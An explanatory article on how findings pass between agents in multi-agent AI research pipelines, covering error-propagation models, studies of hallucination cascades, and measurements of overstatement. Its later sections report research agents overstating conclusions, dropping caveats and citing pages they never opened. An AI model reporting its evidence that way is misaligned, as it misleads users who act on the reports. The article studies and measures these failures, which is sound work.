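# Verifying Intermediate Results in Multi-Agent Research Systems According to the Stakes

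## How research pipelines pass findings from one agent to another

A research pipeline is a software system in which several AI agents answer a user's question by searching for material, taking notes, combining the notes and writing a report of several pages with links to web pages or papers. An agent here is a language model that works in steps and can use tools such as web search. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all sell automated research products, often under the name "deep research", and Anthropic and Microsoft have described how theirs divide the work among several agents or models. According to *Gemini Deep Research agent*, Google's developer documentation for one such product, most tasks should finish within 20 minutes and none may run longer than an hour.

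One agent opens a web page and writes a note about it. A second agent builds on the note and may never open the page. Anything the first agent misread or left out can then affect all the later work. The final report may still link to the page, so the user can't tell whether the agent that cited it had read it.

The lead agent, which many papers call the orchestrator, divides the task, receives the other agents' findings and usually writes the final report. A subagent does one part of the task and returns a result to the lead agent. A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. An intermediate output is anything an agent passes on before the final report, such as an extract, a note, a figure or a verdict. Source documents are the pages, papers and datasets that the system retrieves. A source document may not be the primary source, which is where a fact was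 first recorded. If a pipeline retrieves a newspaper article about a clinical trial, the article is the source document and the trial report is the primary source.

### One run, step by step

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one pipeline, whose lead agent then ran on Claude Opus 4 and its subagents on Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since surpassed both, but Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) describes the same arrangement of a lead agent and subagents.

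The lead agent first analyses the question, decides on an approach and saves the plan to an external memory, because the system cuts off the agent's working text after 200,000 tokens (the words or pieces of words that language models read and write). The lead agent also has to judge how much effort the question deserves. Early versions misjudged this, and some launched 50 subagents for a simple query. Anthropic's engineers therefore added rules of thumb to the instructions: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

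The first handoff happens when the lead agent delegates tasks to subagents. Each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. When the lead agent's instruction was only "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

The subagents, typically three to five, then search in parallel, each running three or more tools at once. They start with short, broad queries and narrow down. After each search, a subagent assesses the result, looks for gaps and writes the next query. Anthropic says the parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

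Research systems turn a retrieved page into a finding by extracting information and taking notes, and some assign these two steps to separate agents. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a pipeline in which reader agents extract information from documents and an aggregator agent combines the extracts for one task into a "mini-report". Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source pipelines and found similar roles in all of them: a searcher that compresses retrieved pages, a researcher that writes notes from the searcher's output, and an orchestrator that assembles the report. They distinguish snippets, which an agent copies word for word from one document, from synthesized text, which a model writes to paraphrase or combine what it has read. A program can confirm that a snippet appears in the page by comparing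 characters, but checking a paraphrase, or whether a snippet is misleading out of context, requires judging meaning.

The lead agent merges the returned findings and decides whether they are enough. If not, it sends out more subagents or changes its approach. AI-Q, an open-source pipeline documented in NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent*, runs this loop twice by default. After each round, the lead agent updates a draft and searches it for gaps.

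In Anthropic's system, a separate CitationAgent goes through the report and the documents after the research loop has ended to find the specific places for citations. This agent did not do the research, and it looks for supporting passages only after the sentences are written, so it can attach a passage on the right subject to a sentence that claims more than the passage does. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes a version of Microsoft's research agent in which one model plans, searches and drafts, and a second reviews the draft before delivery. The second model assesses the sources, requires evidence for each key claim and produces an improved report.

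*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, September 2026) describes a design that removes one of these handoffs by having the agents that do the research also write the text. Several planning agents each run brief searches and propose a plan. A judge agent merges the proposals, a critic looks for missing questions, and a reviser amends the merged plan. The resulting ResearchSpec sets out what every section must cover. Each researcher receives the whole ResearchSpec and one section to write. It gathers its own evidence and drafts the section with citations, so it doesn't have to summarize the evidence for a separate writer.

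Handoffs still occur. A Global Editor reads the assembled draft and orders changes, and Local Editors make them using facts and citations already in the draft. In one published run, a researcher had written that in data from 1963 to 1990, a share's beta (its tendency to move with the market) had no power to explain average returns "when used alone". The editors shortened the passage because another section was to give the details, and their version left out both the dates and the words "when used alone".

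Some systems are far larger. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) cites developer reports of up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps for the Kimi K2.5 model, and up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6.

### Why subagents return summaries

Passing on whole documents would avoid much of this loss, but they could overfill the lead agent's context, the text that a model has before it at a given moment. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens or more while exploring, but often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. If ten subagents read 50,000 tokens each, they would read 500,000 in total, two and a half times the point at which Anthropic's lead agent began to lose text. Ten summaries of that length would total at most 20,000 tokens.

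A larger context window would only partly help, because models recall particular facts less accurately as their context grows, an effect that engineers call context rot. Anthropic traces it partly to the architecture, in which every token can attend to every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of token pairs. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) argues that a subagent is valuable mainly for what it keeps out of the lead agent's context, and that speed is secondary. Garg bases the argument on a single incident and calls it exploratory.

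Summaries also limit token use, which is already high. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. By those figures, a multi-agent system uses just under four times as many tokens as a single agent. This is near the bottom of the range Anthropic gave in January 2026, which was 3 to 10 times for equivalent tasks. The extra tokens come from copying context to each agent, sending messages between agents and writing summaries for handoffs. The cost in dollars is modest. Google estimates $1 to $3 for a typical task, with about 80 searches and 250,000 input tokens, and $3 to $7 for the most thorough version, with up to 160 searches and 900,000 input tokens. Adding a 10,000-token document to a run of that larger size would increase its input by about 1%. Reopening a document for every claim in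 a long report would add much more.

Dividing research among several agents helps more on some tasks than on others. Anthropic's multi-agent system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test, and did especially well on questions that split into many independent searches, such as naming every board member of a group of companies. The LongCat Team found a much smaller difference. Its system's average score on two benchmarks fell from 63.91 to 62.07 when one researcher agent was given the same plan instead of several. These are different tests of different systems, and both grade the finished answer or report, so neither measures what went wrong at the handoffs. Anthropic also warns that some teams spent months on elaborate multi-agent systems before finding that better instructions to a single agent worked as well.

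To preserve the original work alongside the summary, Anthropic recommends that subagents save some kinds of output in full to a file and pass the lead agent a short reference to it. This limits what its engineers call the "game of telephone". The lead agent can then open the file, but it has to decide when doing so is worth the tokens.

### What "verification" can mean

As a hypothetical example of what there is to check, suppose a trial finds that a drug cut strokes by 12% in patients over 75, with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 22%. The result is compatible with anything from almost no benefit to a considerable one. A subagent reads the trial report and notes that the drug "cuts strokes by 12% in older patients". The lead agent reads the note and writes in the final report that the drug "cuts strokes by 12%".

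The last sentence is a claim, a statement that can be true or false on its own. Verifying it can mean asking any of three questions.

A checker can compare an agent's output with its input. The lead agent received the note, which concerns older patients, but its sentence concerns everyone, so the sentence fails. Hirsch and colleagues built their method on this comparison. They assume that what each agent received was correct and ask whether what it wrote follows from that. A statement that nothing in the input supports is a hallucination. An error already present in the input does not count against the agent, so the method can trace a fault to the agent that introduced it. The rates at which agents introduce faults differ widely by role. The comparison takes relatively little work because the checker needs only the agent's own input, not every document behind it.

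*Does the output match the source document?* If the lead agent had copied the note word for word, its output would have passed the previous test but failed this one, because the note doesn't match the trial report. The note refers to older patients, which most readers would take to include a 70-year-old, but the result concerns people over 75. The note also omits the interval. A source supports a claim when, read in context, it gives adequate grounds for the claim. Two common measures use this definition. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany.

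*Is the claim true?* A later and larger trial might find that the drug has no effect, in which case a claim quoted exactly from the first trial's report would still be false. A claim can also be true without support from its source. If the drug turned out to work equally well at every age, "cuts strokes by 12%" would be true, even though the trial report never gave grounds for it. The LongCat Team makes the same distinction when discussing a standard automatic test of citations, which measures whether a page supports a statement but doesn't establish that the page is authoritative or the statement true.

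In products, "verification" means a weaker check than any of these. The final stage of NVIDIA's AI-Q is "citation verification", in which a program compares every citation in the report with a log of the sources that the search tools returned and deletes any citation it cannot match. This catches invented links, but it does not check whether the cited page supports the sentence. The claim "cuts strokes by 12%", with a link to the trial report, would pass even if the report gave a different figure.

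A verifier is a program, agent or person that checks an output and returns a verdict, and a gate is a check at a handoff that an output must pass before the next agent uses it. Verifiers also make mistakes. Their catch rate is the share of wrong outputs they detect, and their false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they reject. Verification also depends on provenance, the record of where a claim came from and what agents did to it, because a verifier that receives only "cuts strokes by 12%" has nothing to compare it with. Such records are often missing. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research, mostly in computing, and found that 83% released their code but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. They conclude that the open question is now whether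 anyone can verify the claims such systems produce, not just whether the systems can finish the task.

Verifying everything is rarely practical. In a single round, a run with ten subagents has ten handoffs down to them and ten back up, before any citation agent starts work, and each note may hold dozens of claims. Comparing every claim with its source at every handoff would repeat much of the research. Some errors also matter more than others. A student who copies "cuts strokes by 12%" into an essay loses little by it, while a doctor who relies on it to treat a patient of 55 may do harm. The stakes of a claim are the loss that follows if it is wrong and someone acts on it. Deciding which handoffs to check, and how thoroughly, means weighing those stakes against the effort of checking.

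## Error propagation: how one agent's mistake reaches the final report

Error propagation is what happens to a mistake after the agent that made it passes its output to another agent. Suppose a subagent reads the trial report on the stroke drug and records a reduction of 21% instead of 12%. The lead agent now has an inherited error, meaning one that was already in the material it received. Four things can then happen to the error.

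The lead agent may copy the figure and pass the error on unchanged. It may use the figure to calculate how many strokes a national programme would prevent, and then recommend the programme, turning one error into several (amplification). It may write only that the drug "reduces strokes", which weakens the error by omitting the wrong number but doesn't restore the right one. Or it may notice that another subagent's note gives 12%, reopen the trial report and correct the figure.

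Checking early in a pipeline is more useful when later agents usually pass errors on or amplify them than when they tend to repair them.

### A chain of agents as an equation

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models a chain in which each agent works on the previous agent's output. Let m be the share of inputs that are wrong, g the probability that an agent makes a new error, and r the probability that a check on an agent's input catches an error.

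An output can go wrong in two ways. The agent may make an error of its own, with probability g. Or it may make none, with probability 1 − g, but work from a wrong input (probability m) that the check missed (probability 1 − r). Adding the two gives the share of wrong outputs, which is also the share of wrong inputs for the next agent:

m(next) = g + (1 − g)(1 − r)m

Suppose the first agent starts with an error-free input and each agent makes a new error 5% of the time. The share of wrong outputs then changes from one agent to the next as follows.

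| Catch rate | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no checks) | 5.0% | 9.8% | 14.3% | 18.5% | 100% |
| 60% | 5.0% | 6.9% | 7.6% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Without checks, an output is right only if no agent so far has made an error. If each agent has a probability g of making one, the share of wrong outputs after n steps is 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ. When g is about 5%, this share passes one half at the fourteenth step and keeps rising towards 100%.

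With checks, the share levels off. The level follows from setting m(next) equal to m and solving, which gives the fixed point:

m = g / (g + r − gr)

For g = 5% and r = 60%, the fixed point is 8.1%. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to it by (1 − g)(1 − r) = 0.38, so a chain of four agents is close to the fixed point and further agents add little.

In the bottom row of the table, a perfect check still leaves 5% of outputs wrong because it examines only what an agent receives, not the errors that agent then makes. Preventing errors can therefore do more than catching them. If better agents halved g to 2.5%, a 60% catch rate would bring the long-run share of wrong outputs down to 4.1%, which is lower than a perfect check achieves at the original g. Adding a check on the finished output, also with a 60% catch rate, would reduce the share after four steps from 7.9% to about 3.2%.

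Anand and Singh tested the formula on 72 combinations of g and r, with 200,000 simulated outputs for each. The largest discrepancy between the formula and the simulation was 0.0029. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show that the formula holds for real agents, because the simulation follows the same rules as the equation and involves no language models.

Several of the equation's assumptions are unrealistic. One is that every output is either right or wrong. A note that says "older patients" when the trial studied people over 75 is somewhere in between, and a chain of agents can lose several such qualifications without any single handoff looking like a failure. Two others are that catching an error also repairs it and that the check never rejects a correct output. The equation also has each output inherit errors from only one input, so it doesn't describe a lead agent that merges many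 notes. If ten notes each have an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 40%, but the expected share of wrong notes is still 5%. Whether errors seem to accumulate can therefore depend on whether one counts claims or whole reports.

The assumption of independence matters most. The equation applies the same catch rate to every error, but real checks miss some kinds far more often than others. Suppose half of all new errors are easy to spot and the check catches every one, while the other half are subtle and it catches only 20%. The average catch rate for new errors is still 60%, but the subtle errors survive and accumulate, so the long-run share of wrong outputs is 12.9% instead of 8.1%. The same problem arises if the checker and the agent run on the same model and tend to misread the same passages. Independence also fails when several subagents read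 the same inaccurate web page, because their notes will agree and still be wrong.

### What the 17-fold figure counts

An often-quoted number, 17.2, seems to show that errors multiply at a much higher rate among agents. Its source, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), compares a single agent with four kinds of team, covering 260 configurations on six benchmarks, including web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft and software repair. In independent teams, the agents don't communicate, and the system combines their outputs at the end. Centralized teams work under a lead agent, as research pipelines do. Decentralized teams debate as equals, and hybrid teams combine a lead agent with some messages between peers. All systems had the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget.

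Kim and colleagues use two measures of "error amplification". The trace-level factor estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause as they compound, based on the tokens in the trace, which is the record of what the agents wrote and did on the way to an answer. A single agent is set at 1. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate on the finished tasks divided by the single agent's. If an agent took a wrong turn and repeated another agent's work but still delivered the right answer, the extra work would count towards the trace-level factor and leave the task-level factor unchanged.

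The trace-level factor is 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at only about 1.1 to 1.3 for some architectures. The last column shows the ratios implied by the study's average success rates, which are of similar size.

| Architecture | Trace-level factor | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
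| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The figure of 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even if a team failed on every task, the ratio would be only 1.87.

Many accounts nevertheless present it as the rate at which mistakes reach the result. The Decoder wrote that errors compound up to 17 times faster than with a single agent, and InfoQ (2026) that independent agents can amplify errors about 17 times when mistakes spread unchecked. The confusion began with the researchers. An earlier version of the paper defined error amplification as a ratio of failure rates. The Google Research post *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) described it as "the rate at which a mistake by one agent propagates to the final result".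 The current version of the paper separates the two measures, but its introduction still says that individual mistakes in independent teams cascade to the final output.

That description fits independent teams poorly, because their agents exchange no messages and so cannot pass mistakes to one another. In the paper's breakdown of errors, these teams have a coordination failure rate of zero. It is therefore unclear what their trace-level factor represents. The factor also did not significantly improve predictions of performance once the analysis accounted for efficiency, overhead and other features of the teams (p = 0.66). This is a weak test, because the study assigns each architecture a single value of the factor for all six benchmarks.

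The study also found that the rate of factual errors averaged 22.7% lower than for a single agent in designs where agents read one another's work, but was 4.6% higher in independent teams. The lead agent in centralized teams helped most with omitted context, meaning a failure to use facts already established. This occurred at a rate of 8.3%, against 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Numerical errors fell less, to 18.3% from between 20.9% and 24.1%. In hybrid teams they rose to 26.4% as rounding errors passed between agents.

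The task also made a large difference. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, centralized teams failed 0.57 times as often as a single agent. On Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last, independent teams failed 1.9 times as often. On the web research benchmark, they failed about 1.16 times as often. The budget averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, whereas one research subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens. Among newer models on the web research benchmark, independent teams of GPT-5.2 agents did worse than a single GPT-5.2 agent, but teams of Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash agents did slightly better than their single-agent counterparts.

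### Do errors always compound?

In Anand and Singh's equation, the share of wrong outputs rises at each handoff only if the chain starts below the fixed point. With g = 5% and r = 60%, a chain that starts with 42% of its inputs wrong drops to 21% after one step and 13% after two. With the same agents and check, the share would rise if every input were correct at the start.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that answers started out poor and got worse as agents revised them. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each later agent received the original question and everything the earlier agents had written, then rewrote the answer. They split each answer into single claims, checked the claims against reference facts, also had a language model judge them, and combined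 the results into a hallucination score from 0 to 1.

The average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains.

Jamshidi and colleagues tracked individual errors by matching each claim with its closest counterpart in the next agent's answer. Across both handoffs, the next agent corrected the claim in 35.2% of the tracked cases, weakened the error in 19.4%, preserved it in 21.3% and amplified it in 7.3%. An error counted as amplified if the claim itself moved further from the facts, not if it led to other errors. The claim disappeared in another 11.4% of cases. Corrections rose from 31.8% at the first handoff to 38.6% at the second, while amplification fell from 8.9% to 5.6%.

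Most errors in this experiment did not grow, and agents corrected more than a third of them, even though no agent's only job was checking. But in 3.8% of the tracked cases, the next agent distorted or removed a correct claim. Factual accuracy, which the study scores separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over three agents. Some of the improvement in hallucination scores came from agents simply saying less.

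The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the order of the models could explain part of it. The average scores of GPT-5.3 (0.417564) and LLaMA-3-70B (0.272413) exactly match the scores for the first and third positions in the chains, so GPT-5.3 evidently always came first in the main experiment and LLaMA always third. The low final score could therefore reflect characteristics of LLaMA's output as much as the benefit of a third reading.

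A smaller comparison in the same paper, which ran the three models in all six possible orders, helps to separate the two. Chains ending with LLaMA had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, and chains ending with GPT-5.3 had final scores of 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it came first and had nothing to revise. Revising other models' answers therefore seems to have lowered its score by about a fifth, so the decline is probably real but smaller than the fall of more than a third in the main experiment.

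Recovery may be even smaller in a research pipeline. The agents in these chains had no source documents and revised the answers from what they had learned in training. This can work for photosynthesis, which appears many times in any large model's training data, but not for a figure that appears only in one trial report. Even among the tested topics, hallucination scores differed, averaging 0.265 for photosynthesis and 0.487 for black holes. A single model with retrieved documents had a worse hallucination score than the three-agent chain (0.352 against 0.272) but better factual accuracy (0.815 against 0.769). Jamshidi and colleagues also describe chains of five and seven agents, and chains with planted errors, but report no results for them. The evidence of recovery therefore covers two handoffs at most.

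### An error at one agent and an error shared by all

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of known errors by running each question twice, once normally and once with an error added, and keeping everything else the same. Any difference between the two runs, beyond the usual randomness of language models, must come from the added error. The main tests used three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a sequential chain, a debate and a vote. The questions required combining facts from several documents.

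An error in the input that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error in only one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. Greater ability offered little protection, since the largest model was the most accurate in every arrangement without errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points to a shared error.

The small loss from a single wrong agent is strong evidence that one mistake does not usually ruin the result. However, the size of the loss depends on what the other agents have read. In these experiments, they could still see the correct evidence, so they could outvote or contradict the agent that had received the error. In a research pipeline, the subagents divide the reading, so if only one of them opens the trial report and notes 21%, no other agent has a reason to object. Agents in such a pipeline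 can also share an error, for example when the lead agent's plan contains a mistake or many websites repeat a false claim.

Yu and colleagues then asked whether each agent's behaviour by itself can predict how far an error will spread. Their model, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), describes each agent in two stages. The first estimates how much the agent's input changes when the source or earlier agents' outputs change. The second estimates how much its output changes when its input changes. Both use paired runs, in which a language model rates the differences between the two versions from 0 to 1 for factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to the source and relevance to the task.

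REPA then chains these estimates in the order the agents work. As an example with invented numbers and only one type of error, suppose an agent passes on 60% of any change in its input, and its output makes up half of what the next agent reads. A change of 0.5 in the first agent's input becomes 0.3 in its output and 0.15 in the next agent's input. If the next agent also passes on 60%, its output changes by 0.09. Where several routes lead to the final answer, REPA adds their contributions.

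The predictions ranked the experimental conditions well. Their rank correlation with the measured effects averaged 0.84 across the three models (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47 for a direct regression that ignored the steps in between. Over the ten sets of questions in the benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, the predictions' rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The predicted sizes of the effects had an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, hardly better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. REPA is thus more useful for finding where a system is vulnerable than for forecasting how much damage an error will do.

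A variant of the method traces damage back to the agent that caused it. It measures how much each agent's work has deteriorated and subtracts the part it can attribute to earlier agents. When the researchers disabled one agent, the variant identified that agent 77% of the time. Choosing the agent whose work had changed most succeeded only 43% of the time, because an agent's work can change a great deal just from receiving bad material. The ratings behind such measurements are also fallible. In a separate test, the judging model's ratings agreed closely with those of stronger reference models on factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less closely on hallucination (0.60).

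### When the receiver corrects or spoils the answer

The numbers in REPA's forward predictions are never negative, so a larger upstream error can't reduce the predicted downstream effect. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) drops this restriction. It distinguishes an agent that adopts an upstream error, one that corrects it, and one that receives a correct answer and replaces it with a wrong one. In the third case the error is new, so a method that only traces mistakes from earlier agents would wrongly search for its cause upstream.

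Their method, IE-Prop (Interaction-Effect Propagation), estimates the risk that an agent's answer is wrong after the agent has written it. It starts with a score for the agent itself, based for example on how confident the model is. For each message the agent received, a small neural network reads the exchange and produces two adjustments, one for the case where the sender was right and one for the case where it was wrong. IE-Prop doesn't know which case applies, so it averages the adjustments according to the sender's own estimated risk. In symbols, for one sender:

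log-odds of error = b + (1 − s)d₀ + s·d₁

Here b is the agent's own score, s is the sender's risk, and d₀ and d₁ are the adjustments when the sender is right and when it is wrong, respectively. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of error to the probability of no error. Any of these terms except s can be negative.

In a hypothetical example, a receiver has a 20% risk before adjustment and its sender is as likely to be wrong as right. If the receiver repeats the sender's answer without question, the adjustments might be −1 and +2, and the risk rises to 29%. If the receiver works through the problem from scratch and rejects the sender's answer, the adjustments might be 0 and −1, and the risk falls to 13%. In a chain, each result becomes the sender's risk for the next step.

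Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on teams of four agents, using mathematics, medical and web-based questions. They scored it by the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen wrong final answer than to a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In 46 of 54 comparisons on the mathematics and medical questions, IE-Prop beat an otherwise similar estimate based only on the receiver's text and confidence. How an agent responds to a message therefore provides information about its reliability that its answer alone doesn't.

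Information from earlier steps added less. In sequential chains, using only the immediate sender's own confidence gave an average score of 0.631, and carrying risk forward from step to step raised it to 0.655. In medical cases where the sender had answered correctly, the method could still identify receivers that had made errors, with scores from 0.68 for the smallest model to 0.88 for the largest.

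All of these were Qwen3 models with at most 4 billion parameters, and much stronger models may correct and override one another at different rates. The learned adjustments are also associations, so they don't prove that a particular message caused an error. IE-Prop needs the receiver's output, so it can't block a bad message before the receiver uses it. It can only be used after the receiver has answered, to flag steps that seem worth rerunning.

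## What a finding loses when it is summarized

A chain of agents can mislead the reader of a report even if no agent invents anything. In the drug-trial example, the subagent's note ("cuts strokes by 12% in older patients") and the lead agent's sentence ("cuts strokes by 12%") both repeat a real number from the trial report, and each is only slightly shorter than the text before it. A summary can lose scope, certainty, conflicting evidence or the link to the source.

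Summarizing a finding can broaden its scope, meaning who or what it covers. For example, a result from a trial of patients over 75 might become a claim about "older patients" in an agent's notes, and then a claim about everyone in the final report.

Certainty is how firmly the evidence supports the finding. The trial's confidence interval, 1% to 22%, disappears at the first handoff, so a reader of the report can't know that the true reduction might be close to zero.

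Conflicting evidence is anything the agents found that counts against the finding. Suppose a second subagent reads another trial of the same drug that found no clear reduction. If the lead agent omits that trial, its summary misrepresents what the agents found, even if it accurately reports the first trial.

A summary can also lose the link between a claim and the document and passage it came from. If the subagent's note doesn't identify the trial report, the lead agent can't reopen it to recover the age limit or the interval. The claim stays the same, but the other losses become harder to notice and repair.

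These losses can occur separately. "Strokes fell by 12% in patients over 75" leaves out the uncertainty, and "the drug may reduce strokes" leaves out the scope. Comparing a sentence with the page it cites can reveal missing scope or uncertainty, but it won't reveal a conflicting trial on a different page.

### How often research reports overstate their evidence

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measures these losses in finished reports. It defines a smoothed claim as a conclusion drawn from combined evidence, where some of the evidence supports at least part of the conclusion, but the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. Smoothed claims are typically partly right, which makes them harder to spot than invented ones.

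Their method starts by extracting a report's main claims, usually four to eight, along with any hedges or conditions beside them. A language model then makes two passes over the full text of the documents the report cites. The supporting pass collects findings that make a claim more plausible. The sceptical pass collects findings that contradict the claim, limit it or show a weaker effect. It also collects evidence for limitations the claim already admits, but this evidence doesn't count against the claim. The model groups the findings from both passes by topic, and GPT-5 then scores each claim from 1 to 5.

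The score depends on the smallest correction that would make the claim match the evidence. A claim scores 1 if it needs no correction and 2 if it needs an added caveat. It scores 3 if its direction is right but its scope, certainty or comparison has to change, 4 if the conclusion has to become much narrower or openly mixed, and 5 if the claim has to be replaced. "Cuts strokes by 12%" would probably score 3, because restricting it to patients over 75 would change what a 55-year-old reader concludes. If equally good trials had found no effect, it would probably score 4.

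The number of objections doesn't decide the score. One report forecast that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards would become "a mainstream component" of training for reasoning models. The supporting pass found 61 relevant items and the sceptical pass 77, but the claim scored only 2. Most of the objections showed that the method had limits or rivals, neither of which contradicts the forecast.

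Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets. Four were general models with web search: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5. The others were Google's Gemini Deep Research and two open research agents, QUEST and DR Tulu. Each range below runs from a system's lowest result on any dataset to its highest.

| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 | Cited pages opened |
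|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% | 9–19% |
| Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% | 16–30% |
| Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% | 0–2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 1–4% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% | 29–74% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% | under 1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% | unknown |

Even in the best case, more than a fifth of the main conclusions needed a material correction. Within any one system, reports that cited more documents were hardly more likely to overstate. The amount of material therefore doesn't seem to have caused the problem, even though Gemini cited the most documents and wrote the longest reports on every dataset.

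The percentages depend heavily on the judge. Two of the researchers scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written each one. GPT-5 came within one point of the first rater on 93% of the claims, close to the 96% for the two raters with each other. However, the first rater gave at least 3 to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored 3 or higher. The first rater's average scores for the systems were also closer together, at 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini, compared with GPT-5's 1.71 and 3.04. Two other judging models gave higher scores than GPT-5 but put the three systems in the sample in the same order, so the ranking is better established than the exact percentages.

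Singha Roy and colleagues describe three recurring patterns. A report may lose a finding's scope by turning a result from one setting into a general rule. It may lose the sources' uncertainty by using wording such as "definitively proves" about a question they leave open. Or it may combine findings that are separately true into a conclusion that nobody tested. One report stated that three techniques for running models more efficiently would together keep very large models fast. Each had worked in particular settings, but none of the cited documents had tested all three at once. A lead agent that merges notes from several subagents is especially likely to make this last mistake, because it may not see the conditions attached to each result.

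### Reading the documents and stating their limits

This happens partly because the systems rarely read what they cite. On one dataset, Luna opened only 19% of its cited pages, and 45 of its 65 reports cited no page that it had opened. It worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, too short to include many of a paper's qualifications. The figures for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 are less certain because they count only full-page retrievals. Anthropic encrypts its search results, so the researchers couldn't see how much text the models received from a search.

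QUEST opened far more pages but still overstated most of its conclusions. When it visits a page, a separate model reads the text and returns evidence and a short summary selected to fit a goal QUEST set beforehand. Research pipelines use the same kind of handoff. If the goal is to find evidence that a drug prevents strokes, the reader model may leave out the age limit because the goal doesn't call for it.

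To test the effect of fuller reading, the researchers had Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrite their reports on 61 questions. For some versions, the models received the full text of the documents cited in their first reports. For some, they were told to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements between sources, avoid combining findings into something stronger, and avoid conclusive wording without clear grounds. The table shows the share of claims that scored 3 or more.

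| Version | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Neither change alone helped Luna much, but together they removed more than half of the material overstatement for both models. Instructing an agent to report limitations does little if it has never seen them.

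The gain may be somewhat smaller than it looks. The instructions closely match what the judge penalizes, and the score measures only overstatement, so a report that hedged everything could do well. The published examples suggest that the models didn't simply hedge everything. One original report called a layered design "the most credible approach" to training models in fields such as healthcare without pooling the data. The version with documents and instructions still recommended the design but added that the sources didn't show that it removed the technical or legal barriers, and the score improved from 3 to 1.

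### What rewriting does to certainty

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies certainty by itself. It defines certainty distortion as the share of rewritten texts that express more or less certainty than the original. Five models paraphrased 397 scientific findings and rewrote them as newspaper reports. They also paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports and simplified them for patients. Another model compared each original with its rewrite twice, in opposite orders, without being told which was which.

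In one case, a radiologist listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. A model's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause. Every medical term was still correct, but a doctor who relied on the paraphrase might stop considering other diagnoses.

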